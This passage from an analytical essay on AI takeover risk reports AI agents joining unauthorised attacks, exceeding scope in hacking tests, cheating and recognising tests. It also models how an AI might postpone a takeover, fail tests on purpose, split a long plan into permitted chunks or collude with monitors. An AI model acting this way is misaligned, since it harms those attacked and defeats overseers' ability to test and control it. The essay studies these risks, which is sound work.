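They also recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but most joined anyway. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part, as a reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, pointed out.

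Conditions were unusually favourable to an attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI called "highly-persistent" and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. METR thinks those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions.

The impossible tasks may have mattered even more. An agent that can't solve its task honestly loses nothing if a forbidden plan fails, so any chance of success is enough reason to try one. If the task is solvable, trying a forbidden plan could lose the agent a success it would have had by following the rules. A follow-up could give the same model solvable and unsolvable tasks and compare how often it breaks the rules on each.

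METR's account has limits. OpenAI could remove confidential material, although METR says the report notes any cut that was important to its conclusions. The records were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. METR also left open whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists this among the questions that METR wants independent investigations to answer.

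### Does a more capable model break the rules more often?

AISI had an incident of its own that summer, during a hacking test on simulated networks. It reviewed 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

The agents had live internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several they couldn't, but didn't explain what they could do on the open internet. AISI considers this omission a possible cause. AISI had also disabled Sol's hacking filters. In October, it published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 acted as it did, and the title calls the episode an alignment failure.

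Smaller violations are common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested on its hacking tasks tried to cheat at least sometimes, where cheating means doing something forbidden or out of scope to achieve the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests. AISI checks the records by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has got away with cheating in its published results.

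On 28 September 2026, AISI published a comparison that seems directly relevant to the effect of greater capability. AISI tested OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation for unrequested attacks on outside targets. It reported that Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Astra is better at hacking than Sol. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it beat Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges and found previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed. But the two models also had different training, so comparing them doesn't establish that a model breaks out more often once it has the skill.

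OpenAI draws nearly the opposite conclusion in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which says that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does. The evidence includes a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious warnings for Astra in that simulation and 73 for Sol, or about one in 1,600 tasks compared with one in 740. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

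Both results could be correct. A model has little to gain from attacking anyone in most programming tasks but a great deal to gain in a hacking test, so it could behave better on ordinary work and worse when a forbidden route is the best way to finish. OpenAI also acknowledges that its alignment tests are limited because a model may realise it is being tested.

Even within a single simulation, a count of completed attacks would reflect both willingness and skill. Suppose Astra and an older model were equally willing to attack, and each tried in 30% of runs. If Astra succeeded in 90% of its attempts and the older model in 20%, they would complete attacks in 27% and 6% of runs. Counting failed attempts too would help to separate skill from willingness. But if Astra made more attempts, that could be because it expected them to work, as would an AI that had previously rejected attacks because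 it expected them to fail. Or its training might have made it more willing whatever the odds. To find out whether better odds make a model more willing, AISI would have to make the outside targets easy to break into in half of Astra's runs and impossible in the other half, then compare how often it tried to attack.

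## What does this mean for when the danger appears?

Suppose the factory AI has a one-in-a-million chance of seizing the country's steel, and the chance grows tenfold every year, reaching 1% in year 4, 10% in year 5 and near certainty in year 6. The AI's goal stays the same. When would its owners first notice something wrong?

An AI that has *rejected* the plan but keeps scoring it will act once the plan's chance of success passes its break-even point. If ordinary business is worth 100 units and failure is worth 0, the break-even point is 91% when success is worth 110, and 0.01% when success is worth a million. The AI with little to gain does nothing until just before year 6, when it probably succeeds. The AI with a huge amount to gain tries soon after year 2 and almost certainly fails, which gives its owners nearly four years' warning, provided that it doesn't think of waiting. In year 1,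 neither AI has a hidden intention for an inspector to find.

If the AI has *not considered* the plan, the date when the danger appears depends on when its search finds the plan. The AI might be strong enough to carry out the plan in year 6 but think of it only in year 9, after a software upgrade or a careless email. Its owners would have seen no failed attempts, and their records would show nine years of honest work. This is the most abrupt of the four cases, though the AI would have made no preparations.

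An AI that has *postponed* the plan behaves well while it waits. Its owners might still notice that its cash reserves are larger than the business needs, or find the plan in a record of its reasoning. It may also act too early and fail if it expects them to replace it. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, describes a very simple version, in which an AI behaves harmlessly until a set date, by which time its developers will have released it. Such an AI only needs to know the date and doesn't have to be able to recognise a test.

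If training has *ruled out* the plan, nothing happens in year 6 or later, as long as what the AI learned still holds.

The owners may also misjudge whether the AI can already carry out drastic actions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a test gives only a lower bound on what a system can do, since the system may do much better in the real world. An AI that can't break out of a test network today might manage it with better tools. An AI that is waiting for a better chance might also fail the test on purpose.

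### Would smaller violations come first?

So far the AI has had only one drastic plan, but plans for taking things can be large or small. An AI may need only a password to use somebody else's computers, while using the planet's iron requires mines, robots and power stations.

Suppose stealing computing power would raise the factory's output from 100 units to 105. If the owners catch the AI, they restrict it a little and output falls to 99. Stealing then raises expected output only if the AI's chance of getting away with it is above (100 − 99) / (105 − 99), or about 17%. An AI that is good with software could reach those odds years before it had any chance of defeating an army. It would probably take money next, then factories. It would take the matter in human bodies very late, because there is so little of it.

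We should therefore expect an AI that does whatever advances its goal to commit smaller offences before drastic ones. The break-ins of 2026 fit this pattern, although they don't show that the agents had a narrow goal.

People also have to understand what they are seeing. In Arbital's example, an AI that wants smiles might start by stretching somebody's face with robot fingers or drawing smiles with a marker pen. Yudkowsky points out that this would be a useful warning only if the programmers recognised it as a small version of a much bigger disaster, and didn't just think it was cute.

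Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expects some kind of warning. He said he couldn't really imagine what would convince him that AI systems would make a treacherous turn without having tried to deceive people before. He later explained that he meant a turn that leads to an existential catastrophe, and that he cares about whether a "warning shot" will greatly increase people's concern before it is too late.

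Somebody had offered Shah a counterexample, in which simulated creatures evolved to slow their reproduction while an experimenter was measuring it. Shah replied that you could equally well call this an earlier case of deception. He didn't find it very informative either way, because the creatures weren't trying to do anything and had arrived at this behavior by trial and error. An AI presumably couldn't learn to take over the world that way, because it would have to try and fail at least a few times first, and people would have to ignore some very obvious warnings.

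I think Shah is right about an AI that improves gradually and acts whenever doing so would help it achieve its goal. But the warning could fail to come in two fairly ordinary ways.

A very fast gain in capability could shorten the warning. If the factory AI's chance of success grew tenfold every week instead of every year, the four years of warning from the ambitious AI would shrink to four weeks. Between two inspections, an AI might pass unnoticed through the whole period in which it could steal computers but not conquer anything.

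The other is that small violations may not be worth the risk to the AI. Suppose the owners announce that they will scrap any AI they catch stealing computing power. Failure is now worth 0, and the break-even chance rises from 17% to 100 / 105, or about 95%. The AI steals less often, as the owners intended, but it now steals only when it is almost sure they won't find out, so they lose most of their warnings. An AI that is waiting for a takeover has even more to lose and might not steal at all, just as Yudkowsky's AI kept quiet about heroin after the tickling incident.

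A mild response to small offences gives the owners more information, but they have to tolerate more offences to get it. They could do better by making thefts easier to detect, because that discourages the AI without making the remaining thefts harder to see.

### The safety-test objection

Testing the AI thoroughly before letting it do anything important seems like a natural response to this. The law lecturer John Danaher examines this idea as an objection to Bostrom's argument in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. Developers would test the AI many times in a realistic simulated environment. If it behaved benevolently every time, they would have good reason to believe that it is benevolent, and they would release it.

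Bostrom's reply is the treacherous turn, in which an unfriendly AI would also behave well in the box so that it would be let out. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a con man. Suppose somebody is supposed to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. You can't reassure yourself on Tuesday by asking him again and again for five dollars, because a con man would hand them over too.

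Danaher worries about where this reasoning leads and compares it to sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion. Some people argue that terrible suffering with no apparent purpose is evidence against a good God. Sceptical theists answer that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so our failure to see a purpose in suffering doesn't show that it has none. Critics say that somebody who believed this wouldn't know whether to rescue a dying child, since the child's death might serve some greater good.

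Bostrom similarly argues that we can't infer what an AI is like from how it seems, because a mind much cleverer than ours could mislead us. If an AI can hide its intelligence as well as its goals, Danaher asks, how do we know that Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson, the program that won a television quiz, isn't already waiting for its chance to act? He suggests that this question may reduce Bostrom's idea to absurdity, because it resembles Hume's doubt that the sun will rise tomorrow. In that case, we should go on trusting the careful testing that has worked so far. Alternatively, Bostrom may be right to take such possibilities seriously, in which case we should be even more worried than he is and shut down AI research altogether.

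Yudkowsky answers that the comparison with God doesn't work, because it is much easier to see why a con man would be charming than how malaria would serve a good purpose. People are suspicious of charming business partners every day without becoming sceptical about everything. He also limits his claim to the short-term results of an AI's outward behaviour, so developers might still learn something by recording its thoughts in a log it can't alter and catching the first intention to hide them. Bostrom is less hopeful, because he thinks the AI might disguise that intention almost as soon as it forms.

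### What a clean test is worth

We can make the dispute more exact with Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Call the factory AI dangerous if it would take drastic action once that served its goal. Suppose the owners start with a 10% probability that it is dangerous, and that a safe AI passes every test. After the AI passes, the probability that it is dangerous is

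0.1 × q / (0.1 × q + 0.9),

where q is the chance that a dangerous AI would have passed as well.

If the tests never offer a drastic action that could work, a dangerous AI that is satisfied with ordinary business passes them all, as with Yudkowsky's five-dollar bills. Then q is 1, and the probability that the AI is dangerous is still 10% after a thousand clean tests.

Now suppose the owners find a test that a dangerous AI would fail half the time, and run five independent versions of it. A dangerous AI would pass all five with probability 1/32, so if the AI passes them all, the probability that it is dangerous falls to about 0.35%. Danaher is right that it would be silly to ignore such strong evidence.

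But a dangerous AI might recognise the tests and behave well in all of them. The table assumes that it recognises either every test or none.

| Chance that a dangerous AI recognises the tests | Probability of danger after 5 clean tests | After 1,000 clean tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.35% | Practically 0 |
| 10% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

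Except in the first row, running the tests another 995 times hardly helps, because an AI that recognised the first five tests will recognise the rest. The owners would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as the AI's reasoning or a test it was less likely to recognise.

The 50% row also describes a mixture of cases. Suppose half of the dangerous AIs have rejected the plan and fail half of the tests that offer them good odds, while the other half have postponed it and recognize and pass every test. If an AI passes five tests, the probability that it is dangerous is 5.4%. About 97% of that risk comes from AIs that are postponing the plan, because the tests have ruled out most of those that rejected it.

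A failed test is harder to interpret if safe AIs sometimes fail too, for instance by stealing a little computing power without meaning to harm anyone. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that safe AIs fail one test in ten while dangerous AIs fail half. A single failure then raises the probability of danger to about 36%. The owners should be alarmed, but the AI is still more likely to be safe than dangerous.

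The con-man argument explains why some tests don't lower the probability, but not why the probability should start at 10%. If you thought there was a one-in-a-billion chance that Watson was plotting something, watching it win a quiz shouldn't change your mind. Nobody has to suspect every machine just because a clever enough one could deceive them. The disagreement is mostly about the starting probability and how likely a particular AI is to recognise a test.

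Arbital compares the inference from weak AIs to strong ones with drawing balls from barrels. After many draws from one barrel, you can predict the next draw from it fairly well, but you can predict draws from a second barrel only if the two are alike. An AI that can take over is in a different barrel from one that can't. This is true, but different barrels can be fairly similar. If an AI refuses drastic action in a simulation where the action would probably succeed, and doesn't suspect that it's in a simulation, its behavior is better evidence about the second barrel than the behavior of an AI that has only ever ordered wire.

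A good test also has to be able to stop a release. Arbital suggests that developers may get frustrated and lower their standards if no AI behaves well enough to pass. The fastest project may also have the least cautious leaders. In either case, the danger would appear even though the tests had worked.

### One very powerful AI, or many

The factory AI in year 6 can take over by itself. Bostrom calls this a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough of a lead in technology and other things to achieve complete world domination. Carlsmith treats it as the extreme case of a broader *global vulnerability condition*, in which people keep their power only because they actively restrict what AIs can do, because the AIs choose not to take over, or both.

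A decisive advantage and global vulnerability imply quite different timing for the danger. A decisive advantage begins at a fairly definite point, when one system gets far enough ahead, and this could happen quickly if capabilities rise fast. Global vulnerability might begin earlier, without any clear event to mark it. For example, AIs might run a hundred paperclip factories, the electricity grid and the software that watches for break-ins. All of them do their jobs, and none could take over alone. But people may no longer be able to stop them if enough of them turn against their owners, and nobody could tell this from how many paperclips the factories make.

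Carlsmith says such a takeover could be coordinated, with AIs working together, or uncoordinated, with AIs acting separately. In a coordinated takeover, for example, an AI that is supposed to report another's misconduct might approve it instead. In an uncoordinated one, a company's best model might turn against people, who ask a rival company's model for help, and that model might then turn against them too, for its own reasons.

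Either kind of takeover by several AIs needs more explanation than a takeover by one. Several AIs must have bad goals. If they cooperate, they need a way to do so and a reason to prefer a deal with each other to a deal with people, even though they will have to share what they gain. If they act separately, they must act at around the same time, because a long gap gives people time to respond to the first before the second begins.

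This gives less protection the more alike the AIs are. Suppose a takeover needs five AIs, and each has a 10% chance of joining in. If they choose independently, the chance that all five join is 1 in 100,000, but if they are copies that always choose alike, it is 10%. Carlsmith expects copies of a model to be highly correlated in whether they are aligned, and thinks some of this correlation probably carries over to models that other companies train with similar methods.

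He also distinguishes an easy takeover, which would very probably succeed, from one with a lower but still significant chance of success. People would probably become vulnerable to the second kind first. At that stage, an AI might still decide an attempt wasn't worth the risk. Its behaviour becomes easier to predict once a takeover is easy, as in Tarsney's result about nearly absolute power.

Carlsmith's hope that no single AI will get a decisive advantage depends on other powerful AIs helping to contain it, so he expects the wider vulnerability to be much harder to avoid. The owners might know that their factory AI could get past their security, but trust it not to want to. From then on, if the AI has considered the plan and rejected it, they are safe only as long as ordinary business serves its goal better. If it hasn't considered the plan, they are safe only until it does.

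### Agents that nobody can safely test

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose not waiting to find out. Their article is about long-term planning agents, which Michael Cohen defines as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The factory AI fits this definition if its planner looks years ahead.

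Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent whose objective is to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to take control away from people who might withhold that reward. They extend the argument to long-term planners in general, and think testing is unlikely to reveal the tendency in sufficiently capable ones. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Cohen worked, says that finding out whether an AI would escape human control if it could requires giving it the opportunity, and then it might escape.

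A simulated opportunity would avoid the dilemma as long as the AI believed it was real. Cohen said in a 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy's podcast that this would work until an AI realised the opportunity was simulated. Researchers could spend years publishing hundreds of papers showing how well the method worked on the best agents of the day, but those results wouldn't apply to the first agent that could recognise a test. AIs would move from the first row of the table to the last, and the old results wouldn't show the change.

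An AI could easily learn to recognise tests before a takeover became feasible, because recognising a test takes much less power than taking over. In 2026, an agent in an AISI test had already identified the institute that was testing it. The owners' tests might therefore stop being useful in year 3, leaving them no good way to learn what the AI would do in year 6.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planners and strictly control the resources needed to build them. In the interview, Cohen suggested listing the capabilities an AI would need to escape human control, then estimating how much computation and what kind of training would produce them. Developers could build systems below that level. He would also allow systems that purely imitate humans, and would relax the rules if somebody worked out how to make long-term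 planners safe. He accepts that some planners could be "not only benign but magnificent" and that a ban would stop some harmless systems, because nobody yet knows how to identify them.

In one design he considers safer, the AI works in a sealed room with one person and cares only about the reward it gets during the current episode. To leave, the person presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens. The AI may fully understand how its advice will affect the world outside, but those effects come too late to change its reward. He admits this would be inconvenient for many businesses. A factory AI that had to wait for somebody to leave the room couldn't respond quickly to a broken machine.

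*Existential risks from AI?* (2024), a blog post that draws on psychology, argues that Cohen and colleagues misunderstand reinforcement learning. According to the post, a reward can make a response more likely without the learner valuing rewards or seeking them out. A system that did value them might work less well, because looking for other sources of reward would distract it. The post adds that engineers who wanted to give an AI self-interest could also give it morality.

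This is a fair objection to assuming that every trained system wants reward. It is weaker against a ban on long-term planners, because the definition covers systems designed to choose plans by how well they serve a goal, however they got that goal. The factory AI's goal is to make paperclips, so it would have a reason to stop its owners from interfering even if reward had never been one of its goals.

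Cohen's exception for imitators is also open to question. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a later paper by Bengio, Cohen and others, warns that an AI that only imitates human goals and ways of thinking could become more capable than people, because it can exchange information faster and run as many copies. For example, a thousand copies of an imitation factory manager, working around the clock, might do things that no human manager could.

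Osogami, who works at IBM, accepts that dangerous planners may behave well in tests, but thinks the computation used in training is the wrong thing to limit. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. But much of an agent's ability to plan comes from computation it does after training, while it works, so an agent below the threshold could become dangerous by thinking longer. Limiting that computation is also difficult, because an agent can store its conclusions for another run or pass them to other agents.

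He would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. He assumes that developers can recognise and exclude harmful single actions, and that a few harmless actions together are still fairly safe. But nobody can be confident that thousands or millions of them are safe together when an AI has chosen each one to fit a plan. In the simplest version of his rule, if experience shows that sequences of up to 100 actions have very low risk, regulators allow sequences of 101.

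This limit would slow a takeover and give people more chances to interrupt it. It would work best against an AI that has not considered the plan or has rejected it, because that AI has no reason to make the shorter sequences look safer than they are. A patient AI could behave perfectly for 100 actions, then for 101, and wait for the limit to reach the length it needed. It could also leave notes for the next run, as one agent in the Hugging Face attack did, and spread a plan of 10,000 actions over a hundred permitted sequences. Regulators would have to notice that those runs belonged together and count them as one sequence.
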